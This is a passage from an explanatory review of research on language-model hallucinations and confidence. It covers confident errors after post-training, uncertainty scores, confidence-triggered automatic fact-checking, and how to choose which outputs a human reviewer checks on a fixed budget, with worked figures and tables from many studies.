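| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. These errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, where models should be uncertain according to the argument about missing facts. The base models were uncertain about these subjects, but the post-trained models often gave made-up answers with near certainty.

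Post-training also increased the number of confident correct answers, so part of the change is a general rise in probabilities, which would not affect a ranking of answers. Most of the post-trained models' errors still fell below 0.95, and the confident ones made up 5% to 16% of all their errors.

Sampling more answers did not help much with the confident errors. When Huang and colleagues took ten more samples for each error, the same false answer kept coming up in 68% of cases. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the 0.835 that Chejarla found on eight recent post-trained models. However, a result near chance would be unsurprising if the 0.51 mainly reflects answers selected for high confidence.

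Part of the cause may be direct preference optimization, a common method of post-training. The model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by reducing this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × gap)

The gap is how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. β is a constant, and σ is the function that probes use to produce a probability. The loss falls from 0.13 when β × gap is 2 to 0.02 when it is 4, but it never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep increasing the model's certainty in the preferred answer, even if the model has no knowledge to support it. The rewards for guessing described earlier add to the problem. Limiting the gap reduced Mistral's confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559 after eight passes through the training data, with slightly higher accuracy.

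*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinations by instruction-trained models, the possible first tokens of the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2, and the share rose with model size. These figures may overstate how often the correct answer itself was likely, because in about 80% of these cases the model started with a token that fits the correct answer and then went wrong. For example, one model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", and a high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that "Adam Smith" had a high probability.

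In the other cases, the model chose a wrong first token even though it gave the right answer substantial probability. One correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which could begin with "Saint", "St" or "C". These tokens had a combined probability of about 0.5, but greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token at 0.31. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning could expose an error like this. Such errors are harder to expose in larger instruction-trained models, which put more probability on the wrong token. That probability averaged 0.31 in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in the base models.

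Some evidence of confident mistakes in newer commercial models comes from a different task, judging whether text contains hallucinations. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), wrong judgements by GPT-6 Luna and especially GPT-6 Sol were most common at the highest level of confidence. These results matter to anyone who uses such a model to check text, but they don't show how often the two models hallucinate with confidence.

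### Right answers that look uncertain

The question about *Lost in Space* has two right answers. Like the ambiguous questions described earlier, it can get a high uncertainty score even when every sampled answer is correct. If six of ten samples name June Lockhart and four name Molly Parker, the semantic entropy is 0.67.

One way to identify such cases is to have a model write clarified versions of the question and answer each one several times. If every answer about the 1960s series names Lockhart and every answer about the 2018 series names Parker, the entropy within each version is 0, and the 0.67 comes entirely from the question's ambiguity. If the answers still vary after clarification, the model may lack the fact.

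*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reviews methods of this kind and argues that medical question answering needs a faster one, since sampling ten answers for each of two clarified versions of a question already means generating 20 more answers. The error predictor that Staliūnaitė and colleagues improved with information about ambiguity doesn't need these extra answers, but some of their models need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. They tested only on English text.

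### How the definition affects the result

How well uncertainty detects hallucinations depends partly on which errors count as hallucinations. Suppose a model gets 300 questions wrong. When asked repeatedly, it gives varying answers to 200 of them and the same wrong answer to the other 100. A detector that flags every question with varying answers finds all the hallucinations if only inconsistent errors count, two-thirds if all errors count, and none if only consistent errors count.

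Farquhar and colleagues count an answer as a confabulation only if it is arbitrary, so disagreement between samples detects confabulations partly by definition. Their AUROC of 0.790 doesn't have this problem because it covers errors of every kind. Simhi and colleagues' study has the reverse problem because it selects errors that the model makes with certainty.

In the audit of definitions mentioned earlier, published in October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own papers had done so.

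The audit proposes three labels for wrong answers, based on how the model responds when the same question is asked in different words and with different settings. It then tests existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The table includes the average share of errors that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed. "Doubt allowed" means that one of the labelling prompts invited the model to say "I don't know".

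| Label | Result of asking again | Share of errors | Share, doubt allowed | Missed | Missed, doubt allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Right at least once | 62% | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| Confabulation | Always wrong, never expresses doubt | 36% | 4% | 34% | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | Never right, expresses doubt at least once | 2% | 32% | 23% | 31% |

"Confabulation" has a broader meaning here than in the work on semantic entropy. Both meanings cover a model that gives a different wrong birthday each time, but only the broader one covers a model that always repeats the same misconception. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found are semantic illusions, because the model answers correctly when asked the same question without the child's passage.

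Letting a model express doubt moved most of the confabulations into the third group, so inviting it to say "I don't know" is an easy way to expose many errors. The detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained, though these were only 4% of all errors. The seven detectors varied so much that the smaller differences in the table mean little.

Rephrasing a question once would often fail to expose a semantic illusion. For the typical question in that group, Gemma correctly answered only 17% of the rephrased versions, and Llama 13%. At 17% per attempt, three independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer 43% of the time. Getting different wrong answers would also be a warning, but the model might repeat the same one.

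### What a checker misses by looking only at uncertain items

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false. A score ranks 60 of the false claims above every true one, but the model is so sure of the other 40 that they are scattered at random among the true claims. If *c* is the share of errors that look like correct claims in this way, the AUROC is:

AUROC = (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5 = 1 − c/2

With *c* at 0.4, the AUROC is 0.80, which is respectable by the standards of the studies above. The checker's results would look like this:

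| Claims checked, most uncertain first | Errors found, on average | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 160 | 64 | 36 |
| 560 | 81 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

The first 60 checks all find errors, and the next 100 find about four. If the checker stops there, about 36 of the 840 unchecked claims are false, and the score doesn't help identify them. Because the score worked so well at first, the checker could easily conclude that nearly all the remaining claims are true.

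Mistral-7B shows the same problem in real data. For every 1,000 questions, the post-trained model gave about 751 answers with an average token probability below 0.95. Checking all of them would find about 521 of the 582 errors, or 90%. But the other 61 errors would be among the 247 unchecked answers, so about a quarter of the answers that seemed safe would be wrong. For the base model, the same rule would leave about 111 answers unchecked, and only four of them would be wrong.

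To see this difference, a checker would have to look at some of the confident answers too, because precision is measured only among the uncertain ones. Checking a random 40 of the post-trained model's 247 confident answers would find about ten errors, enough to show that a high probability from this model is no reason to skip a check.

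## Letting low confidence trigger an automatic check

A program that can search the web can check claims without a person, but each check costs money and can go wrong. Many systems therefore check a claim only when the model's confidence is low. How much this helps depends on how well low confidence predicts errors, how often the checks correct them, and how often they replace a correct claim with a wrong one.

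### Checking phrases while the model writes

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, built an early system of this kind around a GPT-3.5 model that is now obsolete. It works on one sentence at a time:

1. The model lists the key phrases in the sentence it has just written, such as names, places and dates.
2. The system scores each phrase by the lowest probability of any of its tokens. An average could hide the doubt, because a model that is unsure who is president may hesitate over "Joe" and then be nearly certain of "Biden".
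3. For each low-scoring phrase, the model writes a yes/no question, searches the web and answers from the results.
4. If the answer contradicts the sentence, the model rewrites the sentence using the search results. It then continues from the corrected text.

In one example, the model writes that the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. The search confirms the year but not the town, and the model changes the town to Austin, Texas.

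The researchers had the model write an article on each of 150 topics and labelled the first five sentences of each article themselves. Web searches caught 88% of the false phrases but also flagged 32% of the correct ones. When the model answered the same questions from memory, it caught only 46% of the false ones. The searches covered every key phrase, so 88% is an upper limit for a system that checks only the uncertain ones.

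Rewriting fixed 57.6% of the sentences that the system had correctly flagged and introduced an error into 3.06% of those it had wrongly flagged. Some repairs made a sentence true but useless. For example, in an article about Harry S. Kennedy, the model wrote that he was the 35th US president, and the repair changed the subject of the sentence to John F. Kennedy, whom the article was not about.

The complete system reduced the share of sentences with hallucinations from 47.5% to 14.5%. Catching 86% of the false sentences, as the web search did, and repairing 57.6% of those would reduce the share only to about 24%. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from preventing later errors, since the model hallucinated more often after it had already done so in the same article. Prasad and colleagues found a similar effect when they left corrections in the text.

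### Deciding when to search

A model can also answer a question from memory first and search only if its confidence is low, which researchers call adaptive retrieval. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 uncertainty scores with eight systems built for adaptive retrieval, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For each score, a small classifier trained on labelled questions decided when the model should answer again with passages from Wikipedia.

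The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. Maximum entropy is the highest entropy at any token of the answer, so it needs no extra samples. Questions in the last three collections require several facts.

| Questions | Never search | Always search | Maximum entropy | Best purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% (0.22) | 66.6% (2.06) |
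| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% (0.73) | 49.6% (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% (1.00) | 29.8% (2.14) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% (0.95) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 43.8% (3.45) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% (1.00) | 14.0% (3.63) |

The benefit is clearest on TriviaQA. Maximum entropy had an AUROC of only 0.71 on this dataset, but searching for answers to about 110 of the 500 questions raised the number of right answers from 318 to 325. Searching for answers to all 500 would have lowered the number to 305, because irrelevant passages can mislead the model.

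The low-compute score triggered a search nearly every time on the four collections where the model knew few of the answers, so it saved almost nothing. It also trailed on questions that require several facts, where one search is often not enough. The gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 8 percentage points, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the results on these questions as comparable.

The purpose-built systems were often accurate despite being poor at detecting which questions needed a search. DRAGIN, the most accurate on TriviaQA, had an AUROC of 0.52 on that task, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so its advantage probably came from searching about twice per question. Rowen was only 0.6 points more accurate than maximum entropy on TriviaQA, but it made up to 53 model calls per question, compared with 1.2.

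When the researchers trained the classifier on one collection and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. But the model tended to search more often, which reduced the saving.

### Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency

Fact-checking programs can also use a model's confidence to decide whether to search for more evidence. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model either gives a verdict on a claim or searches again, depending on its self-assessed confidence. Compared with earlier fact-checkers, *FIRE* cut model costs by an average factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5, with slightly better results.

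Since stated confidence is often unreliable, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, replaced it with two measurements. The first uses the probabilities of the two verdicts:

certainty = |P(true) − P(false)|

If "true" has a probability of 0.75 and "false" 0.20, the certainty is the difference, 0.55. When the two most likely tokens express the same verdict, the method instead sets the certainty to 1, which can be too high. If "True" has a probability of 0.40, "true" 0.31 and "False" 0.29, the certainty is 1, although the difference between the verdicts is only 0.42.

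For the other measurement, the model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. An entailment model then compares each explanation in one set with each in the other:

consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

Take the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that knows the answer will mention Canberra under either assumption, so its explanations hardly contradict each other. Cut-offs for the two measurements then determine what happens next:

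| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Give the verdict without searching |
| High | Low | Search for facts that would settle the strongest contradiction |
| Low | High | Ask the model what information is missing, then search for it |
| Low | Low | Start a deep search, with repeated queries and a review of the evidence after each |

Wang and colleagues compared the system with FIRE and three fact-checkers that always search. The table shows each one's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for identifying false claims with GPT-4o. SciFact contains scientific claims, FELM-WK contains claims written by language models, and the HoVER claims each require four linked pieces of evidence.

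| System | SciFact | FELM-WK | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| SAFE | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| FIRE | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Certainty and consistency | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The new system came first on all three collections, though with GPT-4o-mini, FIRE did slightly better on false SciFact claims. The SciFact and HoVER tests used fewer than 200 claims each, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The best evidence for the new trigger comes from a test that kept FIRE's search method and changed only the confidence signal. This improved results on all three collections with both models.

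The system may not need to measure both stated confidence and consistency. Combining them gave better calibration than stated confidence alone in all 15 pairings of model and collection, but consistency alone was better calibrated than the combination in nine of them. Deep search may also be unnecessary when only one of the two measurements is low, since a targeted search beat a deep one in five of six comparisons of such cases.

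Wang and colleagues argue that the system avoids needless searches, but they don't report the number of searches or the price. With three explanations for each of the two assumptions, the model writes six explanations and the entailment model makes 18 judgements before any search begins. Xie and colleagues paid about $0.001 per search, and at that price it might be cheaper to search without measuring certainty first. The certainty score also requires token probabilities, which most of the strongest closed models no longer provide.

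### BudgetVerify

A low confidence score shows that an answer may be wrong, but not whether a check would fix it. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, trained a small program, called a router, to predict which check is worth its cost. The system answers questions about company reports, where a typical error is to use the wrong year or divide by the wrong total. After the model has answered, the router chooses one of three options:

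- **No check:** the system returns the answer.
- **Light check:** the model looks for obvious mistakes, such as a miscopied number, and otherwise keeps the answer.
- **Independent solution:** the model solves the problem without seeing the first answer and a calculator does the arithmetic. The system then compares the two answers, and replaces the first only if the numbers behind the new one appear in the report.

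To create training labels, Jenq and Shen ran all three options on 6,251 questions with known answers. The label for each question is the option with the highest value of:

value = correctness − λ × cost

Correctness is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose answering costs 1 unit, a light check brings the total to 1.5 and an independent solution brings it to 3. With λ at 0.1, the values are:

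| First answer | No check | Light check | Independent solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already right, and stays right | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, and either check fixes it | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, and only an independent solution fixes it | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, and neither check fixes it | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.30 |

The best option in the last row is not to check the answer, even though it is wrong. A system that relied on uncertainty alone might send such answers to its most resource-intensive check.

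The router uses the model's stated confidence along with other inputs, including the length of the question, the size of the table, and warning signs such as an answer in another unit when the question asks for a percentage. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with models that don't provide them.

Jenq and Shen tested the routing system on 1,147 new questions with six models, including GPT-5.4 and small Qwen models. They compared it with applying the same option to every answer. For all six models, routing did better than leaving the answers unchecked, and it generally did better than the light check. It could also approach the accuracy of always solving the problem again while using fewer tokens, and sometimes matched or exceeded that accuracy. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the figures, so the saving is hard to convert into money.

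The curves probably overstate the routers' performance somewhat. For each model, the researchers trained four types of router with 26 values of λ, then drew the curve through the ones that did best on the test questions. They did not compare the router with sending a random share of answers to each check, or with a simple confidence cut-off. The study therefore supports selective checking over uniform checking, but doesn't show how much of the gain a simpler trigger would achieve.

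### Errors made by the checker

A fact-checker can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims through a fact-checker that uses a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They first had it search small collections of passages chosen by human annotators. Of the 228 claims that had necessary evidence, a single search found all of it for 226. The checker still got 78 claims wrong, including 56 for which it had the complete evidence.

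One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The checker found a sentence that contradicted the claim and correctly reasoned that it was false, but labelled it "supported". A safety rule detected that no passage supported this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Rules like this changed 24 verdicts. Ten changes made a right verdict wrong, five made a wrong verdict right, and nine did not affect accuracy. One rule, meant for claims that report what somebody said, was triggered by "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

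The researchers then had the checker search all of Wikipedia or, for claims that had circulated in the real world, large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on one set of Wikipedia claims, 74% to 57% on a harder set, and 65% to 36% on the real-world claims. The annotators had found too little evidence to decide 65 of the Wikipedia claims. The checker gave a definite verdict on 48 of them, although a few may be right if the annotators missed evidence.

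More searching did not help much. In one version, the model judged after each search whether it had enough evidence and searched again if not, much as FIRE does. Across the full collections, this corrected five verdicts and made five correct ones wrong, while using more than twice as many model calls. A version that planned its questions in advance corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 wrong, using about 4.6 calls per claim instead of one. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and some of the changes are noise, since 20 of the 293 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated a run with identical requests.

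Checks can also spoil right answers even when they involve no search. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a model to verify its answer about an image can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. Its method therefore uses the verification prompt only when uncertainty exceeds a cut-off.

### What selective checking saves

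*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends judging a complete system by its repairs, workload and cost. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and each check costs $0.02, Xie and colleagues' figure for ordinary automatic checking. If the uncertainty score performs as well as claim-conditioned probability did in *MUCH* (AUROC 0.772), it will flag 48% of false claims and 10% of true ones. That would trigger 176 checks, 96 on false claims and 80 on true ones.

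The checker's errors matter as much as the score's. In one of FIRE's tests, with GPT-4o-mini, the checker recognized 74% of false claims but also judged 16% of true claims to be false. If the system reverses every claim that the checker judges false, the effect on the number of errors is:

errors removed = 0.74 × false claims checked − 0.16 × true claims checked

The last column of the table assumes a more careful repair, in which the model uses the evidence to rewrite the claim. At Varshney and colleagues' rates, rewriting fixes 57.6% of the correctly flagged claims and introduces errors into 3.06% of the wrongly flagged ones.

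| Claims checked | Cost | Errors fixed | True claims spoiled | Net errors removed | Net errors removed, careful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $20.00 | 148.0 | 128.0 | 20.0 | 81.3 |
| 176 at random | $3.52 | 26.0 | 22.5 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| 176 most uncertain | $3.52 | 71.0 | 12.8 | 58.2 | 40.5 |

If the system reverses claims, checking only the uncertain ones removes almost three times as many errors as checking everything, for less than a fifth of the price. The reason is that only about 13% of the other 824 claims are false, so checking them spoils more than it fixes. If a check fixes a share *f* of false claims and spoils a share *d* of true ones, it helps on average only when the chance that the claim is false exceeds:

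break-even chance = d / (f + d)

This is about 18% when the system reverses claims and 1% with careful repair. With careful repair, checking everything is therefore worthwhile if the money is available, but selective checking costs less per error removed ($0.09, compared with $0.25). However, selective checking leaves 104 false claims unexamined, including any that the model stated with high certainty.

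These figures combine results from different models and collections, and they depend on the checker being equally accurate on certain and uncertain claims. But the uncertain claims may be about obscure subjects, where a search is also more likely to fail.

A check can also cost much less than $0.02. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE checked 631 claims for $0.63, or about $0.001 each. With o1-preview, it cost about $0.23 per claim, and F1 on false claims rose only from 0.67 to 0.69. At $0.001 per check, checking all 1,000 claims costs $1 and checking the 176 most uncertain costs about $0.18. Selective checking would then save at most about $0.82, and an uncertainty score that requires several extra answers could easily cost more than that.

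## Choosing what a human should check on a fixed budget

An automatic check can cost less than a cent, but a person may need several minutes to check each claim, so the budget for human checking is usually a fixed number of claims. The reviewer takes that many from the top of the ranking. The value of the work depends on how many errors those claims contain and how many the reviewer can correct.

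### Check sets and effective accuracy

A check set is the list of outputs that a model passes to a person for review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tested check sets on tweets about 16 disasters. For six of the disasters, a model decided whether each of 500 tweets was useful for humanitarian aid. For the other ten, it sorted 300 tweets into five categories, such as "injured or dead people". The model's mistakes were wrong labels on real tweets, not hallucinations, but a disaster manager with limited time, like someone checking claims, must choose which outputs to check.

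The model stated a probability that each of its labels was right, and the least confident 20% went into the check set. The researchers measured the result by effective accuracy, the accuracy of the whole collection after the review:

effective accuracy = (1 − c/n) × accuracy of unchecked labels + (c/n) × accuracy of the person

Here n is the number of tweets and c is the number checked. The study assumes the person is always right, so the last term is 20%.

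GPT-4o-mini labelled 82% of the tweets about an earthquake in Nepal correctly. With a random check set, the unchecked labels would also be about 82% right, which gives an effective accuracy of 0.8 × 82% + 20% = 85.6%. Choosing the least confident labels raised it to 90%. Of the 500 labels, 90 were wrong, so 100 random checks would find about 18 errors, while the 100 least confident labels contained about 40. With a perfect reviewer, the gain follows directly from precision at budget:

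gain over random = share checked × (precision at budget − overall error rate)

For Nepal, the gain is 0.2 × (40% − 18%) = 4.4 percentage points, which is fairly typical. Averaged over all 16 disasters, the gain ranged from about 2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 5 for GPT-4o. All four models in the study are now old.

Effective accuracy can make the unchecked labels look better than they are, because it includes the ones that the person corrected. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the errors that remain among the unchecked items:

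error rate among unchecked items = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share checked)

In the Nepal example, the check set caught 40 of the 90 errors, or 44%, so the error rate among the unchecked labels was 18% × 0.56/0.8 = 12.5%. Even a high effective accuracy may not justify using the model. For an earthquake in California, GPT-4o-mini and the check set reached an effective accuracy of 80%, but 84% of the tweets belonged to one category, so giving every tweet that label would have been more accurate and required no model or reviewer.

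No disaster manager took part in the experiment, and dela Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a perfect reviewer is probably too optimistic. Suppose the reviewer fixes 80% of the wrong labels and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones. The Nepal check set would then yield 32 corrections and 3 new errors, and effective accuracy would be 87.8% instead of 90%. A random check set would reach 84.1%. Some tweets may not have a single correct label, since many of those chosen from the five-category task contained several kinds of information.

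The researchers also tried showing the model a list of labelled tweets and asking it to pick the doubtful ones. This took Llama about 3 seconds per 100 tweets instead of 18. However, the models sometimes returned the wrong number of tweets or altered their identifiers, and their choices changed when the list was reordered. Only GPT-4o beat random selection for every disaster and list length.

### Review budgets for wrong answers

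*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested review budgets on a task closer to the hallucinations in the earlier sections. Three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters read extracts from company filings and calculated figures such as growth rates. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers that a reviewer would find. The model got about 30% of the questions wrong.

| Answers checked | Random order | P(True) | Probe on hidden states | Perfect ranking |
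|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 45% | 66% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 58% | Nearly 100% |

At every budget, using either score to choose which answers to check finds far more errors than choosing at random, but the gap from a perfect ranking grows with the budget. Checking the first 10% of answers as ranked by the probe catches 27% of the errors, and no ranking could catch more than 33%. Checking the first 30% catches 58%, while a perfect ranking would catch nearly all of them. A better score would therefore help more when the reviewer has a larger budget.

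### A queue that is already full of errors

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of this in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Oslo" – "capital of" – "Norway". They had Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 extract such links from 500 documents. Judged against an existing set of labels, about 58% of Qwen's links and 69% of GPT-4.1's were wrong.

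They ranked the facts with a classifier trained on labelled examples, using inputs such as token probabilities, stated confidence and details of the people and places involved. They then added a support check, in which a second model read the document and judged whether it supported each fact. The table shows how many errors a human reviewer would find with each ranking.

| Budget | Extracted by | Facts checked | Errors, random order | Errors, classifier | Errors, classifier and support check |
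|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen | 869 | 504 | 859 | 858 |
| 10% | GPT-4.1 | 844 | 585 | 831 | 840 |
| 30% | Qwen | 2,608 | 1,511 | 2,441 | 2,489 |
| 30% | GPT-4.1 | 2,532 | 1,755 | 2,437 | 2,518 |
| 50% | Qwen | 4,348 | 2,520 | 3,736 | 3,853 |
| 50% | GPT-4.1 | 4,220 | 2,925 | 3,904 | 4,084 |

At a 10% budget, 98.8% of the Qwen facts and 98.5% of the GPT-4.1 facts in the classifier's queue were already wrong. A better ranking can help only by replacing a correct fact in the queue with a wrong one, so the possible gain has a strict limit:

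largest possible gain = min(k, W) − k × precision at budget

k is the number of facts checked, and W is the number of wrong facts in the whole graph. The limit at 10% is 10 more errors for Qwen (869 − 859) and 13 more for GPT-4.1 (844 − 831). The support check found one fewer error for Qwen and nine more for GPT-4.1.

A better ranking could help more when the reviewer checked 50% of the facts. The classifier sent 612 correct Qwen facts to the reviewer, so it missed 612 errors that a perfect ranking would have found with the same number of checks. The support check reduced these misses to 495 for Qwen, and from 316 to 136 for GPT-4.1. These figures exclude errors that even a perfect ranking would have missed with that budget. With the support check, the unchecked half of the Qwen graph still contained about 1,190 errors in total.

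The limit is so tight at 10% because errors are so common. The Qwen graph has 5,039 wrong facts, so the most obvious sixth of them is enough to fill a queue with 869 places. Removing wrong facts at random until they made up 20% of the graph would leave about 914 among 4,571 facts, and the 10% budget would cover 457 checks. Filling the queue with only errors would then take half of them, including many that look plausible, and the classifier would have more trouble telling them from correct facts.

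Lin and colleagues tested this by thinning the errors to 20% without changing any scores. At the 10% budget, the benefit of the support check rose from −1 to 22 errors for Qwen and from 9 to 56 for GPT-4.1. Better scores may therefore help people more when they use accurate models, unless their budget lets them check nearly everything.

The support check raised AUROC from 0.873 to 0.892 for Qwen and from 0.874 to 0.926 for GPT-4.1, but gave almost no benefit at the smallest budget. Gulati and Wunder found the opposite pattern when Qwen2.5 judged its own answers to school mathematics questions. Its verdicts and a probe had AUROCs too close to tell apart, but with time to check 5% of the answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the verdicts did. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors caught averaged over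 every budget from 0 to 100%, so it does not show how well a method works at one particular budget.

The support check used about 199,000 tokens for each human check it saved on GPT-4.1's facts at a 20% budget, and about 69,000 at 30%. Its benefit was reasonably consistent on two further sets of 500 documents, where it found 31 or 32 more errors in GPT-4.1's facts at 20% and about 60 more at 30%. In Qwen's facts, it found 40 more errors in one set and 22 more in the other at 30%, but the gains at 20% were too small to distinguish from chance.

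The figures are precise, but they depend on uncertain labels. Other language models judged that the documents supported 16% to 21% of the facts marked wrong and that the labels had omitted them. No person checked those judgments. The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes, and deleting a wrong fact counted as repairing it.

A small budget can catch most of the errors if there are few of them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) used strong language models to score translations of Buddhist texts from Pali. The 10% scored as riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors, which is possible only if major errors made up no more than about 12% of the sample. In the Qwen knowledge graph, where errors were much more common, even a perfect ranking could find only 17% of them with a 10% budget. However, language models also labelled the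 errors in the translation study, so the 81.6% figure may partly measure agreement between models.

### When a likelier error should wait

Finding an error doesn't always mean the reviewer can fix it. In the knowledge graph, one wrong person or place can make several facts false, so Lin and colleagues ranked people and places for correction by the chance of an error multiplied by the number of facts affected. On new documents, this left more errors than reviewing facts one at a time. Many facts had a second mistake, such as the wrong relation, so correcting the name did not make them true.

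They illustrate this with two facts. The first has a 60% chance of containing both a wrong name and a wrong relation. The second has a 40% chance of containing only a wrong name. Correcting the name never makes the first fact true, but it makes the second true 40% of the time. A reviewer who can only correct names should therefore start with the second, even though the first is more likely to be wrong.

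*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general ranking rule:

review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Repairability is high when the evidence clearly shows what is wrong and there is only one sensible correction. Impact measures how serious the error would be, and cost measures the effort of reviewing the answer. The researchers chose the repairability and impact weights by hand for five kinds of error and gave every review a cost of 1.

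| Kind of error | Repairability | Impact | Repairability × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |

Suppose one answer says that a treatment works for all patients, and there is a 90% chance that it overstates the evidence. Another gives a company's revenue, and there is a 60% chance that the model copied the wrong number from a table. Their review values are:

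overstated scope: 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 / 1 = 0.16

wrong number: 0.6 × 1.00 × 1 / 1 = 0.60

The reviewer checks the revenue figure first. They can correct it by looking at the table, but may have to reread the research to find out which patients the treatment helps. If the revenue figure took four times as long to check, its value would fall to 0.15 and the reviewer would check the treatment claim first.

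The researchers tested the rule on 720 answers about company reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other half. With a 20% budget, the reviewer could check 144 answers. The table shows the share of the 360 wrong answers that remained after this review.

| Ranking | Unreviewed | Still wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.800 | 0.911 |
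| Risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The first column shows the same limit as the knowledge graph. With 360 errors and 144 checks, at least 216 errors (0.600 of the total) must go unreviewed. Ranking by risk alone already filled about 142 of the 144 places with errors, but the reviewer could repair only about 43 of them, compared with about 102 when the queue was ranked by review value.

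This result depends heavily on how the researchers designed the test. They counted every wrong number and reversed direction as repairable, but no overstated scope or wrong conclusion. The hand-set weights favour the same kinds of error, so a ranking that uses them was likely to do well. Park and colleagues also tested other weights. When they randomly changed the two components of repairability by up to 0.3, review value stayed ahead in 84% of trials, but raising both components by 0.2 for every kind of error removed the advantage (0.888 against 0.881).

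When the researchers weighted each wrong answer by its impact, the share left unreviewed also rose, from 0.549 with risk alone to 0.668 with review value. The review-value queue missed every overstated claim. With these weights, an answer that is certain to overstate its scope has a value of 0.18, less than a number with a 20% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who can't correct such an answer can often delete it or add a warning, but the researchers gave no credit for either. A team using this rule could estimate repairability from its own past reviews and count useful deletions as successes.

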